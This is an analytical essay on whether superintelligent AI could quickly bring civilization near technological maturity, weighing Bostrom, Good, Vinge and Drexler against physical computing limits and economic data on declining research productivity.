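# Technological Maturity and the Speed of Scientific Discovery by Superintelligent AI

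## What the claim says

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that once machines do scientific research better than people can, technologies that seem centuries away could arrive within years, and civilization could soon come close to the limit of what technology can do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, presented the idea in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* He said that machines will become better inventors than people and will invent "on digital timescales", meaning at a pace that depends on computer hardware rather than on human brains and working lives. He called the result a "telescoping of the future", in which inventions that might otherwise have taken people a very long time would arrive close together.

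Bostrom's examples were cures for ageing, the settlement of space, tiny robots that copy themselves, and "uploading", which means transferring a person's mind into a computer. He granted that this sounds like science fiction, but held that all of it is consistent with the laws of physics. He said a superintelligence could develop these things "possibly quite rapidly", but gave no figure. In an undated statement that the entrepreneur Vikas Shah published on his website Thought Economics, Bostrom went a little further, though he still gave no date. He said developments that once seemed "millennia away" would come soon after machine intelligence arrives.

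In the talk, Bostrom supports this expectation partly by comparing Kanzi, an ape who learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Their brains are much alike. Only about 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor, too few for evolution to build complicated new machinery, so fairly minor changes in the brain must explain how humans went from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles. A further change in whatever does the thinking might then matter just as much.

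The comparison leaves out time, though. Earlier in the talk, Bostrom shrinks the history of the Earth to one year, which makes the human species ten minutes old and industry two seconds old. By these figures, people have existed about 300 times as long as industry has. Human intelligence was evidently not enough to produce advanced technology quickly; people also had to accumulate knowledge and tools and grow in number. Bostrom can answer that a faster mind would get through the same process sooner, and computer hardware is much faster than the brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 100 metres per second, but at the speed of light in a computer. Computers can also be as large as a warehouse, since they don't have to fit inside a skull.

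Both arguments rest on a premise from Bostrom's short 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, that human brain power is "arguably" the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops. If he is right, more and faster thinking should speed up nearly everything, but much of the expected gain disappears if something else is often the limit, such as the time an experiment takes.

### Superintelligence and technological maturity

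In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997 and published in 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among them social skills, creativity in science and general wisdom. Under this definition, it could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition. They do things that no single person can do, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition compares the machine with the best individual, whereas the present pace of science comes from a very large number of people working at once. A single machine could be a better physicist than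 anyone alive and still do less physics in a year than all living physicists together. The TED talk's conclusion therefore also requires the machine to be very fast or to exist in many copies. In support of copies, Bostrom argued that once one artificial intellect masters a field, others can load its program and perform at the same level without repeating the training.

A civilization is technologically mature when its capabilities bring both the productivity of its economy and its power over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Bostrom introduced this definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats it. The definition concerns what a civilization is able to do. On a natural reading, a civilization that can build and launch self-replicating spacecraft already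 has that part of maturity, even if the craft need thousands of years to reach their destinations. The words "close to" and "feasibly" leave room for argument, since nobody knows where the maximum lies or how close a civilization must come to it.

Bostrom and two co-authors imagine cheap, generally intelligent machines that can replace almost all human labour, including research. Such machines could speed up research and development and so bring technological maturity closer. They think economic growth rates would rise "plausibly by several orders of magnitude", and that technology might stop ageing from limiting human lifespans not long after superintelligence appears. Their subject is policy, and they treat the scenario as an assumption, saying that they do not offer sufficient evidence for it.

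### Good, Drexler and Vinge

The idea predates Bostrom's work by several decades. I. J. Good, a British statistician, sketched it in 1962 in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of scientists' conjectures. He supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton or better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

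I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the self-improvement loop its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom's talk borrows the phrase "last invention", and its second half is about the condition that Good attached to it.

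Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that many people have since questioned this. The weak step is from "could design better machines" to an explosion. If every improvement makes the next one much harder to find, machines can keep improving for a long time without improving quickly. Yudkowsky therefore treats this as a question about growth rates, asking how much extra intelligence results from investing intelligence in improving it. Good also thought that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. This is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the machine is to build, but it has little bearing on what would happen to science once the machine existed.

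In *Engines of Creation*, first published in 1986, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described where technology might end up. He envisioned molecular assemblers, devices that would build objects with atom-by-atom precision. The abstract of the later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, gives three reasons to think assemblers are possible: living things already contain molecular machines, chemists can already synthesize complex molecules, and the principles of physics allow it. Assemblers able to copy themselves could build almost anything from common raw materials, including more assemblers. They would affect how fast technology advances as well as what it can make, because good designs are of little use while factories take years to build. But the argument then depends on assemblers as well as a thinking machine, and nobody had built either.

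In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that developments people had thought might take "a million years", if they came at all, would probably happen in the next century. He based his argument on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying solutions out in the world. People can run through "what if" cases in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. The analogy applies better to some problems than to others, because running through cases in the head works only for someone who already knows enough about how the world behaves, and researchers in a new field are often still trying to find that out.

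Vinge also distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. He called a humanlike mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He asked whether a thousand years of dog thought, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. Bostrom similarly uses "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with roughly human abilities but much greater speed.

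### Four different speeds

Writers on this subject often slide from one quantity to another. Someone shows that computers are millions of times faster than neurons, and a few sentences later the stars are within reach. There are at least four things to keep apart:

- thinking speed: how quickly a machine does a piece of mental work that would take a person a given time
- research speed: how much scientific and technical knowledge advances per calendar year
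- time to a technology: how long it takes until a particular thing, say a cure for ageing, exists and works
- time to maturity: how long it takes until capabilities in general are close to the feasible maximum.

The largest numbers in circulation are for thinking speed. Vinge considers a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. Such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Comparing the switching speeds of transistors and neurons does not establish a figure like that, because the brain performs many operations at once. Bostrom estimated its capacity at between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. A processor that did a billion operations per second, one at a time, would therefore need between a day and three years to do what a brain does in one second. Real machines make up the difference by running many processors in parallel, so thinking speed depends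 on the amount of hardware and how well the software uses it, as well as on switching speed.

The speed of research depends on how fast minds think, but also on how many there are, how good they are, and what they have to wait for. If a project takes one month of thought and eleven months of waiting for mice to age, making only the thinking a million times faster shortens it from twelve months to about eleven. People who expect a large acceleration reply that a better mind would also choose more informative experiments, run many at once, or replace some of them with calculation. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the quality and quantity of thought, so evidence that AI thinks faster isn't enough to support it.

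A particular technology may come late even if research as a whole moves quickly. People have to want it, pay for it, build it and find out whether it works, and a treatment said to add fifty years to human life is hard to confirm within five years. In 1997, Bostrom made the related point about computers that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, but not when.

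Bostrom's own paper, for example, correctly forecast the growth of computing power, but the human-level AI he hoped this would help produce had not arrived by 2008. He calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10^14 operations per second, the lower estimate of the brain's capacity, between 2004 and 2008, and he guessed that neuroscience might explain the brain's basic principles by about 2012. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14. In 2008, he noted that no major breakthrough had occurred and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

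Time to maturity is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on the distance left to cover as well as on the speed. Bostrom has conjectured that a civilization which keeps up its scientific and technological efforts will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities (the Technological Completion Conjecture), but he sets no time limit. A civilization with perfect computers and mediocre medicine is not mature, so the date depends heavily on when the last important capability arrives. A decade of astonishing progress could well be followed by a long period of slow progress on the remaining problems. It is therefore consistent to expect cures for ageing within a few years of superintelligence but maturity much later.

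### Years of progress

Writers usually express how much faster research might go in years of progress. One year of progress is the amount technology advances in a year at the average rate of the last century.

years of progress = (rate during the period ÷ average rate over the last century) × calendar years

When people estimate that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade, they mean that technology would advance at ten times its average rate for ten years. If the rate changes during that period, the total is the sum of each year's progress.

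By contrast, when Vinge and Bostrom spoke of a million years or of millennia, they were referring to the dates at which people had vaguely expected certain inventions. Vinge's million years within a century would be a ten-thousandfold acceleration if it were a measurement, but his "if ever" shows that he was not calculating one. An invention that people expected in the year 5000 may turn out to require three thousand years of ordinary progress, or one clever idea.

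Even in its stricter sense, the unit has a serious weakness, because advances in different fields have no common measure. Computing power grew a thousandfold in ten years at the fastest rate that Bostrom reported. Worldwide life expectancy roughly doubled in a century. Neither number can be converted into the other, so it means little to ask which field made more progress. The same problem arises within single fields. Bostrom remarks that nobody is quite sure whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, is about the number of transistors on a given area, the speed of the chip, or the computing power that a dollar buys. For decades these rose together and the question hardly mattered. He warned that they might stop rising together, and then the amount of progress in a decade of chip-making would depend on which of them one counted.

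AI makes this problem worse, because nobody expects it to speed up all fields equally. Suppose that in one decade mathematics advances by two hundred years and the treatment of heart disease by fifteen. Someone who weights the two equally gets an average of about 108 years of progress, while someone who gives medicine nine-tenths of the weight gets about 34, and both calculations are correct. Economic output is one way to choose the weights, and Bostrom uses a graph of world output over 10,000 years to show how unusual the present is. But output measures a discovery by what people can sell or make with it, so a complete account of how the universe began might register as almost no progress.

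## Physical arguments about speed and limits

The physical case for fast machine thought starts with the speed of computer chips compared with neurons. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom writes that a microprocessor running at about 2 billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron. Anything a brain does in under a second can therefore involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, so it has to do a great many things in parallel, and it copes badly with calculations that need a long chain of steps. Bostrom does not conclude that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person.

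### From fast parts to fast thought

A neuron and a transistor do different amounts of work each time they act. In *brain vs deep learning singularity*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) pointed to findings that the connections between neurons process information themselves, and that neurons can learn even when they do not fire. He thought such findings raised the brain's estimated computing power by many orders of magnitude. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, partly allows for this by assuming that one neural step takes a thousand transistor operations. This reduces the transistor's speed advantage from ten million times to ten thousand, but nobody knows whether a thousand is the right allowance.

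Fast parts also have to pass their results to each other. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares how quickly brains and computers move information around internally. It estimates that the brain makes between 18 trillion and 640 trillion transfers a second. Supercomputers of the time had vastly faster components but made fewer transfers, though by less than a factor of ten. The estimate rests on several assumptions, and computers have improved since. In AI hardware too, moving data between memory and processors can come to take more time than the calculation itself, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level.

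Measured speeds of AI systems are more useful than either comparison. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table gives output speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a running comparison of AI models, as of the end of October 2026. The other columns are calculated from these speeds using rough figures for English: three-quarters of a word per token, a human reading speed of 240 words a minute and a human typing speed of 40.

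| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Times human reading | Times human typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 3,600 | 15 | 89 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 3,700 | 16 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 4,400 | 18 | 109 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 681 | 31,000 | 128 | 766 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 75,000 | 312 | 1,871 |

The strongest models therefore write about a hundred times faster than a typist. The much faster models are weaker or of unknown strength. K2 Horizon scores 18 on the leaderboard's intelligence index, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Celeris-1 has no score. Speed also depends on how a company runs its model. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* reported 54 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra in the same setting.

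Writing speed can understate or overstate how fast a model thinks. Models take in text far faster than they produce it (several books in seconds, according to Genewein and colleagues). But they do much of their reasoning by writing it out, sometimes at enormous length. Claude Opus 5.5 in its strongest setting took nearly eleven minutes to begin its answer. If it generated tokens at its usual rate throughout, it wrote about 62,000 of them first, and a person who saw the answer at once would have answered much sooner. So no single factor describes how much faster than people present AI thinks. The factor is somewhere around a hundred for producing text, and may be much larger or below one for other work.

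### Faster minds and more minds

Computing power can make one mind faster or run more minds at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search.

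Some work is easy to divide. Ten thousand copies of a program can each evaluate a different candidate drug or read a different page. *agents running in parallel get there faster* describes research assistants built on language models that already fetch and read many web pages at once, which gives a better answer without a longer wait.

Other work has to happen in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks can be filled in independently, so extra processors help. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, and the solver must follow a long chain of deductions. A pile of easy puzzles and a single hard puzzle may need the same total computation, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

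Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, gives an exact distinction between parallel and serial problems. Roughly, a problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so if the power is two, about 400 steps are enough. Problems without such a circuit are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues assume that some problems ordinary computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

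One example from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. Finding the state of a cell after a thousand steps generally requires working through all thousand. Colliding particles behave similarly. A suitable arrangement of billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a general method for predicting their motion exactly cannot skip ahead either. This may limit how far fast minds can replace experiments with simulation, because more processors will not always shorten the simulation. Liu and colleagues note two important exceptions. Their results concern the hardest cases, and most practical cases may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and it may be possible to compute one in parallel.

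Research contains a good deal of work that can be divided among many researchers and a good deal that must be done in sequence. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, each takes a day of thought, and each depends on the result of the one before. One researcher finishes in a hundred days, a mind ten times faster finishes in ten, and a million copies of the original researcher still need about a hundred. The copies can try to get ahead by preparing for every possible result, but if each step has two possible results, covering every sequence of ten steps takes 1,024 workers, and covering twenty takes more than a million. Guessing which results are likely would cut these numbers a lot, which is one reason better judgement can be worth more than extra staff.

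The advantage of copies is that they can be added quickly. Genewein and colleagues start from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that sustaining Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If AI systems could do the same research, a company could run about 20 times as many within hours by reassigning computers from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

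Genewein and colleagues then estimate how long it would take before 18 times as many artificial researchers cost no more than the original number. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI software 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about elevenfold annual growth, which they round down to tenfold to get an estimate of a little more than a year. They acknowledge that higher spending does not make anything cheaper, and say that the growth figure may be "a bit lower" without it. Leaving spending out reduces annual growth to 4.5-fold and lengthens the wait to nearly two years. That is still much quicker than training people, so the correction weakens their argument only slightly.

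Genewein and colleagues calculate that if all three trends lasted a decade, the world could run ten billion times as much of today's AI. They do not treat that as equivalent to ten billion good researchers. Human organizations benefit from numbers partly because their members know different things, and they regard it as an open question how far a crowd of near-identical programs can match this. If one copy makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions the possibility that it will run short, in which case extra artificial researchers would have less to work with.

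These arguments affect what counts as superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard than Bostrom, who compares the machine with the best individual. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Their definition allows the system to consist of millions of copies.

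### Thirty days at a thousandfold speed

Suppose a mind runs 1,000 times faster than ours and sets up an experiment that takes 30 days. For the mind, the wait lasts 30,000 days, or about 82 years, which is enough time for two forty-year careers of thought. A mathematician running at the same speed, who needs no laboratory, would finish one such career in just over two weeks.

While waiting for an experiment, the fast mind could analyse old data, plan the next step for each likely result, or design a better experiment. After some decades of this, though, it would probably have few useful things left to think about until new data arrived. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that digital researchers in general still have to wait for experiments, however fast they run. The fast mind would also have to wait for other computers, and a simulation that runs for one day would take 2.7 years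 of its time.

Bostrom's own illustration uses a higher speed. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his passage about a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom adds that a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, though the figure for a one-metre fall is about an hour and a quarter. A thesis in an afternoon is plausible for a subject that needs only books and thought, but in most laboratory sciences the student spends much of the time waiting for physical processes that faster thinking would not shorten.

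Very high speed also conflicts with size, another advantage Bostrom lists. Nerve signals are so slow that a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across if a signal must reach any part of it and return within ten milliseconds. A computer that communicates at the speed of light could meet the same condition at the size of a dwarf planet. But to a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, ten milliseconds would feel like nearly three hours. A planet-sized computer could therefore hold a huge number of fast minds, or one vast mind that thinks at a moderate pace, but not one vast mind whose distant parts communicate at a million times human speed.

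### Whether technology has an end point

The arguments so far concern how fast a machine might do research, but Bostrom's claim that civilization could soon come close to technological maturity also assumes that there is a limit and that research eventually gets near it. His Technological Completion Conjecture, a version of this assumption, holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", civilization will sooner or later obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" (Bostrom 2009, *The Future of Humanity*).

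A possible technology is consistent with physical law and the materials available. Like the definition of technological maturity, Bostrom's conjecture concerns what a civilization is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. He bases the conjecture on the idea that research priorities matter less and less in the long run. Even a neglected field benefits as instruments and general understanding improve, and eventually a tiny effort is enough to complete the remaining work.

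Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false:

- Some important capability might depend on a technology that physics permits but that is so hard to develop that even endless effort would never produce it.
- Some important capability might depend on a technology that people could have developed but never do, even though research continues.

A technology might never be developed, for example, because it requires a century of dangerous trials that every generation refuses to run. Someone can also accept the conjecture but deny that technological maturity will come, because they expect research to stop first.

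Neither possibility is far-fetched, but the first matters more for a forecast about speed. The conjecture sets no time limit, so anyone who infers from it that maturity will come soon after superintelligence must also assume that the remaining capabilities are easy enough for a fast mind to develop quickly. The conjecture also leaves "important" and "basic" undefined, so a defender can always answer an apparent exception by saying that the missing capability was not really basic. This makes the conjecture harder to refute but less informative.

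### Machines that nobody can build yet

Claims about technological maturity depend on knowing which technologies are possible. Bostrom thinks people can often work this out by a method that Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulation and deduction from established laws to study physical systems that nobody can yet build. To show that a capability is possible, an engineer needs only one design that would work under known physics, preferably with generous margins for error, and does not have to predict which device people will build first. Spaceflight is a good precedent, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's speed to its fuel in 1903, about four decades before any rocket reached space. Bostrom grants that the method will not always settle whether something is feasible, but he considers it arguably the best available.

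Drexler applied it to molecular manufacturing, the use of tiny machines to build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) contains calculations for molecular bearings, gears and manipulators. The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms near the site, all moving together, so a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. He said the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too big to fit in the space (the "fat fingers" problem) and would stick to the atoms they were holding (the "sticky fingers" problem).

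Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, have none and still build complicated molecules reliably. In a 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley argued instead that if the machines worked like enzymes, they would presumably need water, and then they could not make steel or silicon chips, which nothing in living cells produces. If they worked without water and enzymes, he said, Drexler needed to explain the chemistry, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react as intended. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would replace the solvent by bringing the right molecules together and keeping the wrong ones apart.

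Other critics focused on physics. Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that at the scale of molecules everything shakes and surfaces stick together, and that living cells work well with flexible machinery that exploits these conditions. Drexler's designs, by contrast, are small versions of stiff factory machines. *Nanosystems* includes calculations of the effects of heat, and Drexler's answer is that sufficiently stiff parts stay close enough to their intended positions.

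Smalley's objection about fingers is weak because it applies to a machine that Drexler did not design. His question about the chemistry is much better, and general calculations do not answer it. Showing that a structure would hold together if it existed does not identify a series of reactions that would produce it from present materials. A committee of the US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2006, judging that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing would attain. On that evidence, molecular manufacturing might be a capability that a fast researcher would soon reach, but it could equally be Bostrom's first kind of exception, a technology that is possible but will always be too hard to develop.

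### How far physics lets computers go

For computers, physicists have worked out limits that do not depend on any particular design. Rolf Landauer found one for energy. Whenever a computer erases a bit of information, it must give off at least this much heat:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If a computer did 10^17 operations a second, Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, and erased one bit in each, its minimum power would be about 0.0003 watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts. The comparison is loose, since an operation in a brain may well erase more than one bit, but the limit still leaves room for computers far more energy-efficient than the brain.

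Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann had wrongly guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the output, so in principle it need not give off any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only such reversible operations.

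Lloyd's own limit concerns speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one clearly distinct state to another, and the time is shorter the more energy the system has. From this he derives:

maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ (π × ħ)

E is the computer's energy in joules and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses all the energy in its matter (mc², about 9 × 10^16 joules) for computing. It could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This total rate is the same whether the laptop runs one very fast sequence of operations or many slow ones, because dividing the energy among more components slows each down in proportion.

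Lloyd warns that computers may never reach such limits. Ordinary computers fall far short because nearly all their energy stays locked up in the mass of their particles. The limit may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for how gravity restricts the accuracy of clocks, and its limits are a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. If that is right, the limits do favour many slower processes over a single fast one after all. Even the lower figures are more than 10^20 times Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

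These bounds show how much room there is for improvement, but not how hard the improvements would be to make. A one-kilogram computer that does 10^17 operations a second would need 112 doublings in speed to reach Lloyd's limit, which would take about 224 years at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years. Superintelligent designers might make these doublings much faster, or get stuck after ten. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and the designers' pace would likewise depend on their ingenuity.

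More computation also helps little on some problems. Suppose a design has 200 yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. At one operation per combination, the ultimate laptop would need about 94 years, and every ten extra choices would multiply the time by about a thousand. Researchers usually avoid such searches by finding a shortcut or accepting a good answer instead of the best one. How much a superintelligence could do therefore depends heavily on which shortcuts exist, and that can't be derived from Lloyd's formula.

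Most of the inventions on Bostrom's list have no comparable formula. Genewein and colleagues review the known limits on a superintelligence, from the speed of light to the time it takes to build things, and conclude that these limits do not easily show whether it could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Physics does not appear to forbid a cure for ageing, but someone would have to study cells to find out whether there is one that a doctor could give to a living patient.

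## What the history of research shows about returns to effort

Nobody can calculate from physics alone how much effort the remaining inventions would take. Economists have compared the effort put into past research with how fast it advanced. In most of the fields they examined, effort grew many times over while the pace of advance stayed about the same.

The best-known figures come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2020. They define:

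research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate is usually the yearly percentage increase in whatever the researchers are trying to improve. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of highly educated workers. This measure therefore includes equipment spending, and it gives less weight to less able researchers as long as pay reflects ability.

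Chips are the clearest case, and the source of the 18-fold figure that Genewein and colleagues use. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Other choices of which companies' spending to count mostly give a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold. The table compares chips with some of the other cases that Bloom and colleagues studied.

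| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
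| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold | 19 |
| Deaths from cancer | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 |

For heart disease and cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and effort by the number of scientific publications. The results depend heavily on which publications they count. If they count only clinical trials, research productivity falls 25-fold for heart disease and about 5-fold for cancer. Cancer research also became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it declined, so progress in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder.

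New fields might make up for exhausted ones, as electric power did for steam. Bloom and colleagues tested this using total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They found the same decline across the whole US economy, and estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

The halving times can mislead because chips improved enormously over the period, while the economy's productivity grew only a few times over. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that each doubling of transistor numbers raised the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate by about 15%, while each doubling of the whole economy's productivity raised it about tenfold.

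### Whether percentage growth is the right measure

All this depends on treating a steady percentage as a steady flow of ideas. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, showed how much this assumption matters. The yearly increase in the number of transistors on a chip was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Researchers became about 64,000 times more productive over that period if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

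For chips, percentage growth seems the better measure. A thousand extra transistors would have been a large improvement to a chip of 1971, which had a few thousand, but would make almost no difference to one with billions. The criticism is stronger for crop yields and US TFP. Guzey and colleagues point out that both have grown by about the same amount each year, so their percentage growth would have fallen even if researchers had delivered the same improvement every year.

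The evidence for straight-line growth in TFP is fairly strong. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that US TFP has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. He fitted a straight line and a constant growth rate to the data up to 1983, and the straight line predicted TFP through 2019 much better. Across 23 countries, ten-year forecasts that assumed a constant growth rate had errors 30% to 60% larger than straight-line forecasts. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same conclusion for the United States, even though their statistical method started by giving the straight line a low probability.

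But research productivity still declines under straight-line growth. Philippon dates the last change in the size of the yearly US additions to around 1930. If they have stayed about the same since then while research effort rose 23-fold, each addition now takes about 23 times as many researchers. That is less than the 41-fold decline, but still steep. Philippon concluded that his model "does not necessarily solve the research productivity puzzle", as quoted in *Additive Growth* by the blogger himaginary (2022). Bloom and colleagues similarly replied to Guzey and colleagues that if even straight-line growth takes rapidly rising effort, percentage growth must be getting harder to achieve.

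Guzey and colleagues also doubt that TFP measures innovation at all. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Recessions, bad management and money invested in the wrong places all reduce TFP, whatever researchers discover.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate discovery from growth by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms grew less for a given number of patents. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a newsletter from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, considers what this would mean for AI. Bloom and colleagues' account implies that an economy needs more and better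 researchers, but the newsletter raises the possibility that the real constraint lies elsewhere. That would be bad for economic growth but not necessarily for technological maturity, which depends on what a civilization is able to do. Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, though, since firms can file more of them for smaller inventions.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations provide a measure of research that does not depend on growth. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used them to score how disruptive about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. If later authors cite a paper but none of the works in its reference list, the paper has apparently replaced those works and counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as building on earlier work. The score runs from 1 for the most disruptive work to −1 for the least. The average fell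 by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Holst and colleagues objected in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that missing data explain the fall. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, the maximum, if anyone cites it, because the score counts no citations to earlier work it drew on. About 970,000 papers in the data had this score, and 97% of them had no recorded references. Most of the original documents did have references, which the database had missed. Such errors were more common among older papers, so they made early science look more disruptive than it was.

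In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that a fifth of their critics' sample, including millions of editorials, obituaries and comments, was not research. Such items seldom have references. The paper also noted that the critics' own statistical model, meant to correct for the problem, still showed a statistically significant decline. But with millions of papers, even a very small decline can be significant. Disruptiveness has probably fallen, but the original estimate of a decline of more than 90% is hard to trust.

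### The burden of knowledge

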